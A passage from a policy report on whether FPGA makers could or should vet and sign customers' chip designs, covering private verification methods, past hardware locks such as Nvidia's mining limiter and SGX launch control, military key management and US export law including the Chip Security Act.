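*ZSafe* (Liu, Parker and Luo, 2026) handles larger designs. It proves that a circuit can never reach a state that the rule forbids, which is called a safety property. The usual way to prove this is to find a fact that is true when the circuit starts and stays true after every clock tick. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 each time always holds an even number, so it can never reach 7. Liu and colleagues tested ZSafe on 69 problems adapted from a hardware verification competition, with circuits of up to 300,000 gates, and proved 90% of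 them within an hour.

That is a big improvement, but a design that filled one of Amazon's F2 FPGAs could have millions of gates. An hour per design would also be slow for engineers who try several builds a day. A maker could require proofs only for finished versions, or ask for simpler proofs. Proving that a secret netlist has fewer than 1,000 arithmetic blocks should be much easier than proving how it behaves for every input.

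#### From the netlist to the bitstream

These proofs are about a netlist, but the chip loads a bitstream. A customer could prove that one netlist is harmless and then load a bitstream made from another. In the sale Shen and colleagues have in mind, the buyer eventually receives the design and can check that it is the one in the proof, but an inspector who never sees the design can't make that check.

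The customer would therefore need a second proof, that the bitstream with a particular hash came from the approved netlist. Zynq hashes bitstreams with SHA-3/384. Hashing a 26-megabyte file takes about 250,000 runs of the hash function's core, each with 38,400 AND gates, or nearly 10 billion gates in all. Proving this may be feasible, because the proof only has to cover one complete calculation instead of every possible input. The conversion from netlist to bitstream is a bigger obstacle, since FPGA makers keep most of its details secret. The maker could do the conversion in a protected processor area, but the customer would then have to trust that area as well.

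### Keeping the rule secret too

An inspector may also want to hide the rule, so that customers can't design around it. *BlindMarket* (2026) offers a way to do this for people who buy and sell circuit designs. It uses two-party computation, in which two computers calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

The seller writes the design as a logical formula, hides it with random bits and sends it to the buyer. The seller then supplies the random bits to the joint computation, and the buyer supplies the hidden formula and the property to check. The computation removes the random bits internally and searches for a case in which the design violates the property. Both sides learn only whether such a case exists.

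If an FPGA inspector used this method, customers would need a limit on the number of questions. Each answer reveals one bit, so 20 well-chosen questions could distinguish among about a million possible designs. The customer wouldn't know whether the inspector was asking about a forbidden circuit or a competitor's preferred technique. The method also doesn't show whether the customer later loads the design that the inspector asked about.

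### Putting the checker on the chip

The 2023 patent *Scalable runtime validation for on-device design rule checks* describes a chip that checks each bitstream as it loads. The chip holds a list of harmful settings for its multiplexers, the switches that select which wire drives a track. The design software produces this list. A circuit called the validator compares the incoming bitstream with the list and reports an error if it finds a match.

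Suppose a multiplexer has four input wires and one control bit for each. The setting 0100 connects the second wire, which is normal. The setting 0110 connects the second and third wires, which causes a short circuit if one carries a 1 and the other a 0. Of the 16 possible settings, the list would include the 11 that connect more than one wire. AWS prevents such short circuits by generating every bitstream itself. With a validator on the chip, a provider could accept finished bitstreams without this risk.

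On a chip that decrypts its own bitstreams, the validator could run after decryption, so the design would never leave the customer's control in readable form. The customer wouldn't have to wait for a reviewer or a signature, and the maker wouldn't have to handle thousands of builds a day. The check would also keep working if the maker went out of business.

A signature can enforce any decision an inspector can make, however complicated, but the patented validator only checks for listed settings in known places. A similar circuit could probably block a network port or the internal configuration port, and perhaps count the arithmetic blocks in use. If a customer could replace parts of the design while the chip was operating, the validator would have to keep a running total, or the customer could get around a limit of 1,000 blocks by loading 600 and then another 600. Finding combinational loops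 would be harder, because the validator would have to trace connections across the whole chip.

The chip would also have to protect the list of rules. An owner who could replace the list with an empty one could load anything, so the maker would probably have to sign the list or build it permanently into the chip. With a signed list, the maker would still hold a key, but would use it to sign a few rule updates instead of every design.

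The patent does not establish that anyone has built the validator, and whether any FPGA on sale includes one remains an open question.

### Which rules could each method enforce?

| Method | Rules it suits | Whom or what people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processor area | Any automatic check, including a neural-network scanner | The processor's maker, the FPGA's maker and the author of the inspection program |
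| DS+DLD | Yes-or-no checks that every harmless design answers in the same way | The makers of both security modules and the certificate authority |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Exact properties, such as matching a public circuit or never reaching a forbidden state | Whoever confirms that the bitstream came from the netlist |
| Two-party computation | Exact properties that the inspector wants to keep secret | Whoever confirms that the bitstream came from the design, and the inspector's choice of questions |
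| Checker on the chip | Forbidden settings or ports, and perhaps limits on the number of blocks | The chip's maker and whoever controls the list of rules |

A protected area is the most practical way to enforce rules against electrical harm today, because it can run existing scanners on existing processors. A checker on the chip would be better if the rules were few, simple and rarely changed. None of the methods could enforce a rule about a design's purpose, because the netlist doesn't contain the software and model weights that the customer sends later.

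Private checking also makes mistakes harder to correct. A human reviewer couldn't clear a false alarm without seeing the circuit, so the customer would have to reveal the design, change it without knowing what triggered the alarm, or abandon it.

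## Does the cloud example carry over to FPGAs that people own?

Even a check that kept every design secret would leave open why an FPGA maker should have a say over a chip it has already sold. Cloud vetting looks like a precedent, and an argument from it would go roughly like this:

1. Cloud providers inspect every FPGA design before it runs.
2. Their customers accept this.
3. The reasons that justify inspecting designs for rented FPGAs also apply to FPGAs that people own.
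4. FPGA makers may therefore inspect every design for the chips they sell, and block the ones that break the rules.

The first premise is true of AWS and, until it retires its FPGA machines, of Azure. But both companies check designs for electrical faults and forbidden connections, so their practice is not a precedent for judging what a design is for.

The second premise suffers from a selection effect. Companies that refuse to show Amazon their designs buy their own cards, so Amazon's customers are those who decided that renting was worth revealing their designs. A maker of telephone equipment or missiles might well decide otherwise.

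Most of the argument rests on the third premise.

### Renting and owning

| | FPGA rented in the cloud | FPGA that someone has bought |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip? | The provider | The customer |
| Who generates the bitstream? | The provider | The customer, with the maker's software or open-source tools |
| Who controls loading? | The provider | The customer, who can also connect a cable to the debug port |
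| Who pays if a design damages the chip? | The provider | The customer |
| What did the customer agree to? | The provider's terms of service | A sale, and a licence for the design software |
| What can a customer who objects do? | Buy a card or use another service | Redesign the product around another maker's chip |

A cloud provider can restrict the designs its customers load onto its FPGAs because it owns the chips and has to repair or replace them, but a manufacturer doesn't have the same say over FPGAs it has sold.

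An FPGA maker could take over some of the cloud provider's roles. It could control which bitstreams load by putting its own key in the chip's fuses, and it could generate the bitstreams itself by running a compiling service on its own servers. It could even keep ownership by leasing chips instead of selling them. Leasing might work for accelerator cards in data centres, but an FPGA soldered into a car or a missile can't easily go back to the maker.

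The argument from damage is harder to apply to FPGAs that people own. A power-hammering circuit on a rented FPGA can put the machine out of service for the next customer, but someone who runs one at home ruins their own board. AI regulators worry about harm to third parties, which doesn't depend on who owns the chip. That could justify checking both kinds of FPGA, but the justification would be the danger of the computation, not the cloud example. Supporters of such checks would have to show that the danger is large. Their best example so far is running language models of moderate size, which people can also do on a gaming GPU.

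Contracts also give a maker less control after a sale. An AWS customer, who can close the account at any time, accepts terms that let Amazon suspend the account if it threatens the service. An FPGA may pass from a distributor to a board maker, then to an equipment company and finally to a second-hand buyer, who isn't bound by the maker's contract with the distributor. American patent law doesn't give the maker control over later owners either. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount on condition that nobody refilled them, and in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that its patent rights in each cartridge had ended with the sale. A maker that wanted to control later owners would therefore depend mainly on the lock in the chip.

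Finally, a cloud customer who dislikes inspection can leave fairly easily. To switch FPGA makers, an equipment company would have to redesign its circuit board and recompile its design for a different chip. If the law bound every American maker, the only alternative might be a Chinese maker.

The third premise therefore fails on ownership, damage, agreement and the freedom to leave. Cloud vetting is good evidence that a company can routinely check customers' designs automatically, but it doesn't show that a manufacturer is entitled to do so. Product regulation is a better precedent. The law requires car manufacturers to fit emission controls and radio manufacturers to keep to permitted frequencies in order to protect other people.

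### Four earlier locks

Manufacturers have restricted hardware after selling it before, for several different reasons.

#### AMD processors tied to one brand of server

AMD's EPYC server processors have a feature called Platform Secure Boot. When a processor first starts in a server whose maker uses the feature, it can write the hash of the maker's key into its own fuses. From then on, it runs only start-up firmware that the maker has signed. The key slots on a Zynq chip work in almost the same way.

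Server companies such as Dell and Lenovo wanted the lock to stop attackers from replacing the firmware. It makes that harder, but a processor from a Dell server also won't start in another company's server. Buyers of used processors now have to ask which brand of server a chip has been in. HPE, a competitor, said in 2020 that it did not burn its key into the processors.

The processor lock is still in use, and its fuses can't be reset. Most people who buy a new server never move the processor, so they get the protection and don't notice the restriction. The restriction does affect second-hand buyers, who had no part in the decision. An FPGA locked to its own maker would be easier to resell because any approved design would still run on it, but the new owner would need the maker's approval for any new design.

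#### Intel's approval of SGX programs

On the first processors with Intel's SGX, released in 2015, a program could run in a fully protected area, called an enclave, only if Intel had approved its developer. A launch program signed by Intel checked the developer against Intel's list. Anyone could run an enclave in debug mode, but that left its contents readable.

Intel wanted this control partly to keep malware out of enclaves, which antivirus software can't scan. It approved developers without inspecting each program, much like an FPGA maker that signed its customers' secondary keys, so an approved developer could still have written a harmful enclave. Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas of MIT objected in 2016 that the licensing gave Intel power over which software companies could compete.

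Intel later added Flexible Launch Control, which lets whoever runs the machine choose the launch key. Linux developers had opposed supporting SGX if Intel kept the final say. The SGX support that entered the main Linux kernel in February 2021 works only on processors that let the operating system set the key. Intel gave way because a server feature without Linux support has a small market. FPGA makers depend less on any single outside group, although their largest customers could apply similar pressure.

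#### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers and sold a separate line to miners. It later added the limiter to newly made versions of other cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", but didn't slow the cards people already owned.

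In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limiter from the RTX 3060. By that August, mining software could run the newer limited cards at about 70% of their full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had reached full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit from its drivers soon afterwards.

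This lock is the closest of the four to a rule about purpose. Its target was also unusually easy to detect, because Ethereum mining repeats one published algorithm with a distinctive pattern of memory use. Even so, people with a financial reason to break the lock did so in only about 15 months. An AI model's size, number format and order of operations can all be changed, so a limiter would have much less to recognise.

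#### Router firmware

In March 2015 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi routers to explain how they prevented owners from installing other firmware, and gave the open-source program DD-WRT as an example. The FCC was worried about interference with weather radar near airports, because modified firmware can make a router transmit on forbidden frequencies or with too much power.

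The FCC only needed to control the radio, but the cheapest way for a manufacturer to comply was to lock all the software. That October, more than 200 experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, wrote to the FCC. They argued that manufacturers often abandon old routers and that volunteers' firmware fixes security flaws. In November the FCC withdrew the question about DD-WRT and said it had not meant to ban open-source firmware.

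TP-Link, a large router maker, locked its American models in 2016 anyway. That August, it paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case about routers that could exceed the power limits. As part of the settlement, it agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that owners could install other firmware while the radio stayed within its limits.

An FPGA regulator could use the same compromise and restrict only the part of the chip that poses a danger. For example, a fixed circuit could block certain network ports and leave the rest of the chip open. This works only if the danger comes from a specific part of the chip, such as a radio transmitter.

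#### Apple's longer-lasting lock

The limits on SGX, mining and routers all stopped owners from doing something they wanted, and all three weakened or ended within about six years. iPhones are the obvious counterexample. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, mention that Apple uses an on-chip mechanism to keep unauthorised apps off them. Apple has reviewed apps since 2008, and said in 2021 that about 500 reviewers handled around 100,000 submissions a week. That is about 5 million a year, close to the number of FPGA builds in the earlier example, where ten-minute reviews would take 556 people.

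Apple lets developers test unreviewed apps on a limited number of registered devices, and an FPGA maker might issue development certificates that work in a similar way. So a manufacturer can approve software for hardware that people own, at Apple's scale, and keep its customers.

But an app reviewer can open the app and see what it does, while an FPGA inspector has only a netlist and can't see the data that will arrive later. Most iPhone buyers also never write an app, whereas companies buy FPGAs to load their own designs. Apple's control has also met political resistance, and since 2024 EU law has made Apple allow other app stores, although it still runs a basic check on their apps.

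### Power in a few hands

AMD and Altera sell most of the world's FPGAs by value. AMD also sells GPUs and ready-made circuit blocks, so under a maker-signature requirement it would be approving designs that compete with its own products. It might gain an advantage just by reviewing those designs slowly, without refusing any, and an early look at a competitor's accelerator would also be useful to it.

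A maker might also use the lock to enforce its own commercial terms. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies could use hardware mechanisms this way, and give the example of customers who breach Nvidia's terms by linking together gaming GPUs, which cost less than data-centre models, for AI training. Similarly, an FPGA maker could sell one chip at two prices and refuse to sign AI designs for the cheaper version. O'Gara and colleagues count such enforcement as a possible benefit because it would give companies a reason to adopt the mechanisms, but it would also give FPGA customers a reason to oppose them.

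The usual remedy would be to separate inspection from the maker. An independent body could publish the rules, approve designs and hear appeals, while the maker's loader only checked for the approval. This would solve most of the competition problem, but it would also give the independent body, or the government behind it, a record of who was building what. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use careless hardware controls for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the verifying, why anyone should trust them, and how they would keep the information secure. They suggest collecting only the minimum, such as whether a training run passed a threshold. An FPGA inspector couldn't collect so little, because it would have to inspect the design itself.

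### A key worth stealing

In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole a large amount of data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove its mining limit. The data included two certificates for signing software. Other criminals soon used them to exploit trust in Nvidia by signing malware, and some versions of Windows accepted the signatures even though the certificates had expired.

A theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, is closer to the FPGA case. In 2023 a ransomware gang published the stolen files, and the security company Binarly found that they included Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI products. Boot Guard stores the hash of the computer maker's key in fuses and checks start-up firmware against it. Owners couldn't replace the hash, so anyone with the published keys could sign firmware that their machines would accept.

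Supporters of central signing could reply that the MSI case shows the risk of having many companies protect their own keys. AMD could afford better protection than most of its customers, and a small company may now keep its signing key on an engineer's laptop. Central signing might make thefts rarer, though each would do far more damage. The balance also depends on who is trying to steal the key. An ordinary criminal may give up on a well-protected key, but central signing would give a foreign intelligence service more reason to try.

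### Researchers and small firms

A university group might compile dozens of versions of an experimental circuit in a week, often with its own tools. Students would have to register before they could make an LED blink, and a start-up might have to wait for approval when it had only a week's money left. A large company could hire someone to deal with the maker, so the same delay would be a smaller burden for it.

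O'Gara and colleagues recommend aiming hardware mechanisms at the few companies that train frontier models and leaving out start-ups and academics, an approach they call more feasible and more desirable. A rule for every FPGA would do the opposite, because it would cover start-ups and academics but barely affect frontier developers, who train their models on GPUs and in-house accelerators.

An exemption for small chips would let students keep their boards and remove much of the burden at little risk. The largest Artix-7 has 740 arithmetic blocks, compared with 9,024 in Amazon's VU47P. Even if each block worked as fast as the VU47P's, matching the peak 8-bit arithmetic of one H100 would take about 750 of these chips. At $300 a board, they would cost $225,000, several times the price of an H100, before counting cables and electricity.

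Research on large FPGAs would remain a problem. University groups use the same data-centre cards as companies, and their research includes new accelerator designs. Development certificates for named boards would help them, but the issuer would have to decide who counted as a researcher.

### Military users need their own keys

The National Security Agency (NSA) publishes guidance on protecting FPGAs in American military equipment. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) covers the first level of assurance, which addresses the cheapest and most likely attacks. It recommends that each defence programme generate and store all its authentication keys in a tamper-resistant machine under its own control, and keep a list of the people who may use the keys. It also recommends loading private keys into the FPGAs after assembly, in a facility approved for secret work.

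The system should then authenticate the design every time the FPGA loads it, including during remote updates and when part of the circuit changes while the rest keeps running. NSA warns that built-in features often protect these later changes less well than the first load, so the programme may have to add its own check. NSA also recommends disabling the debug pins before the equipment goes into service.

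NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) covers a second level, for systems whose failure would seriously harm American personnel, property or interests. Programmes at this level must also generate and hold their own keys, and consider that an attacker might tamper with the FPGA maker's design software while the maker is developing it. NSA's remedy for such tampering is to check that the finished design is logically equivalent to the original.

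A maker-signature requirement would conflict with this guidance, because the programme would not control the key used to approve which designs could load. The maker, or a machine it ran, would also have to process designs for radars and missiles, but NSA wants people with security clearances to do the design work in a protected environment.

NSA does rely on makers' signatures for other things. A programme can check whether an FPGA is genuine by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a unique key that the maker has certified. NSA also recommends checking the signature on the maker's design software. In both cases the maker vouches for its own product, and the programme still decides what the chip runs.

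If the chip required signatures from both the maker and the programme, nobody could load a design without the programme's consent. But the maker could still delay an urgent change during a war, and an enemy could target the maker's signing service. A military exemption would be simpler. The NSA already lets programmes propose alternative safeguards, but an exemption would more likely require the maker to sell unlocked chips to approved buyers.

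Those buyers would then have to keep the unlocked chips out of the ordinary market. Some procedures that would help already exist. The NSA recommends tracking every production FPGA by its unique identifier from arrival to departure, and the Joint Federated Assurance Center, which supports the guidance, asks programmes to report which FPGAs they use and briefly describe the purpose. It is easier to ask defence contractors for this tracking and reporting than to ask every company that buys a chip.

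The armed forces already have a related dispute with their suppliers over repairing their own equipment. Both chambers' versions of the 2027 defence bill would give the services more ability to do so, but the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that major reforms will survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Either way, the services are unlikely to welcome another veto held by a supplier.

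### Could export law impose the rule?

AMD could lock its new chips without any change in the law, but its customers could then buy from Altera. If the makers agreed to lock their chips, they might face an antitrust case. A requirement that covers every maker would probably have to come from a government.

American export law already covers some FPGAs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export-control list, and category 3A090 is its entry for advanced computing chips. The notes to that entry mention field-programmable logic devices, a group that includes FPGAs, alongside GPUs and custom chips. The entry covers a chip only if it is also fast enough.

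BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier criteria with simpler ones, based mainly on a score called total processing performance. To get the score, an exporter multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, and some data-centre chips fall under the entry from 1,600. An H100 scores

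1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The VU47P scores about 32 × 8 = 256 with 8-bit numbers. Its arithmetic blocks can also multiply numbers of up to 27 bits, at half as many operations, which gives 16 × 27 = 432. Both scores are far below both thresholds. They leave out the extra multipliers that a customer could build from look-up tables, which are harder to count on a chip with no fixed circuit. Versal chips with ready-made AI processors come closer to the thresholds, so their exporters have to calculate more carefully.

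Another entry, 3A001, covers large FPGAs by name, based on how many connections they have and how fast they can send data. An exporter may therefore need a licence for an FPGA that computes too slowly to fall under 3A090.

BIS has since extended these controls. In January 2025, it added a note to the top tier of 3A090 under which it presumes that many chips made with advanced processes belong in that tier unless a trusted company designed or packaged them (Federal Register, 2025). A correction published that February refers to a worldwide licence requirement for the top tier (Federal Register, 2025). A few months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that had introduced this requirement. Even that requirement applied only to exporting a chip, re-exporting it, or transferring it within a foreign country, so it did not cover a company in Ohio buying an FPGA from a distributor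 in Texas.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, Congress's main proposal for putting controls on chips, aims to stop smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, its lead sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

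Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted exported AI chips to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be a location signal, but regular inspections or statements from a trusted American company would also count. The text covers products in 3A090 and related categories, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. The VU47P is too slow for 3A090, so it would probably not be covered unless Commerce read "substantially similar" broadly.

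The act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a physical change to a chip for location checks, or any mechanism on chips inside the United States. It doesn't forbid such measures under other laws, but it would be hard to cite as authority for requiring a maker's signature on every FPGA design.

The act's later stages come slightly closer to controlling use. Within two years, Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and could then require them for exports. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this could take about four years in all, based on the committee's similar version. Rehman also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days in the original bill to a year.

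The act was close to passing in early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controversy over Nvidia's dealings with China had increased support for stricter chip controls. Congressional leaders then agreed to put the act in the final defence bill with few changes, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). But Congress had not yet published or passed the final bill, and its wording could differ from Huizenga's.

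The debate also gives governments reason not to take manufacturers' objections at face value. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this. A government that asked FPGA makers about signing designs would do better to request a demonstration than to rely on their opinion.

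Eastland reports that Nvidia is starting to require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of their chips for government audits. So a maker can set conditions on hardware that its customers own, at least when those customers are few and need to buy from it again. But FPGA makers have thousands of customers, many of whom buy through distributors and may never deal with the maker directly.

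### Could any law reach domestic sales?

Several other American laws reach part of the way:

- The Commerce Department can block deals in technology from foreign adversaries. It might use this power against Chinese FPGAs, but not against AMD's.
- The FCC can set conditions on radio equipment, as it did with routers. That would cover an FPGA in a base station but not one in a server.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president give priority to certain contracts and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers, but a permanent lock on customers' designs would be a much bigger step.
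- The government can set conditions on the equipment it buys. It could ask for locked FPGAs in its own data centres, though its military programmes need keys of their own.

A closer parallel in form is the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which allows the European Commission to require that certain classes of radio equipment accept new software only after someone has shown that the equipment and software together comply with the rules. This is almost the same principle as a maker-signature requirement, but it applies only to radios and to the directive's own safety and interference standards.

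It is also unclear what an American agency could require of a chipmaker without a new law. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, and Apple refused. Bernabei and colleagues explain that the FBI then paid a private company to break into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple to help. A demand that AMD change how all its chips work would raise a broader version of that question.

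Congress could require locks on new FPGAs sold in the United States, since it has wide power over interstate trade. Owners of existing chips would have a stronger case against a compulsory update, because it would take away something they had already paid for. Researchers might also object on free speech grounds, since American courts have treated source code as protected expression in encryption cases, and an FPGA design begins as source code. The government could reply that it was regulating what a chip does, not what anyone may publish. This would be more convincing for a narrow rule about dangerous circuits than for a rule that made every designer ask permission.
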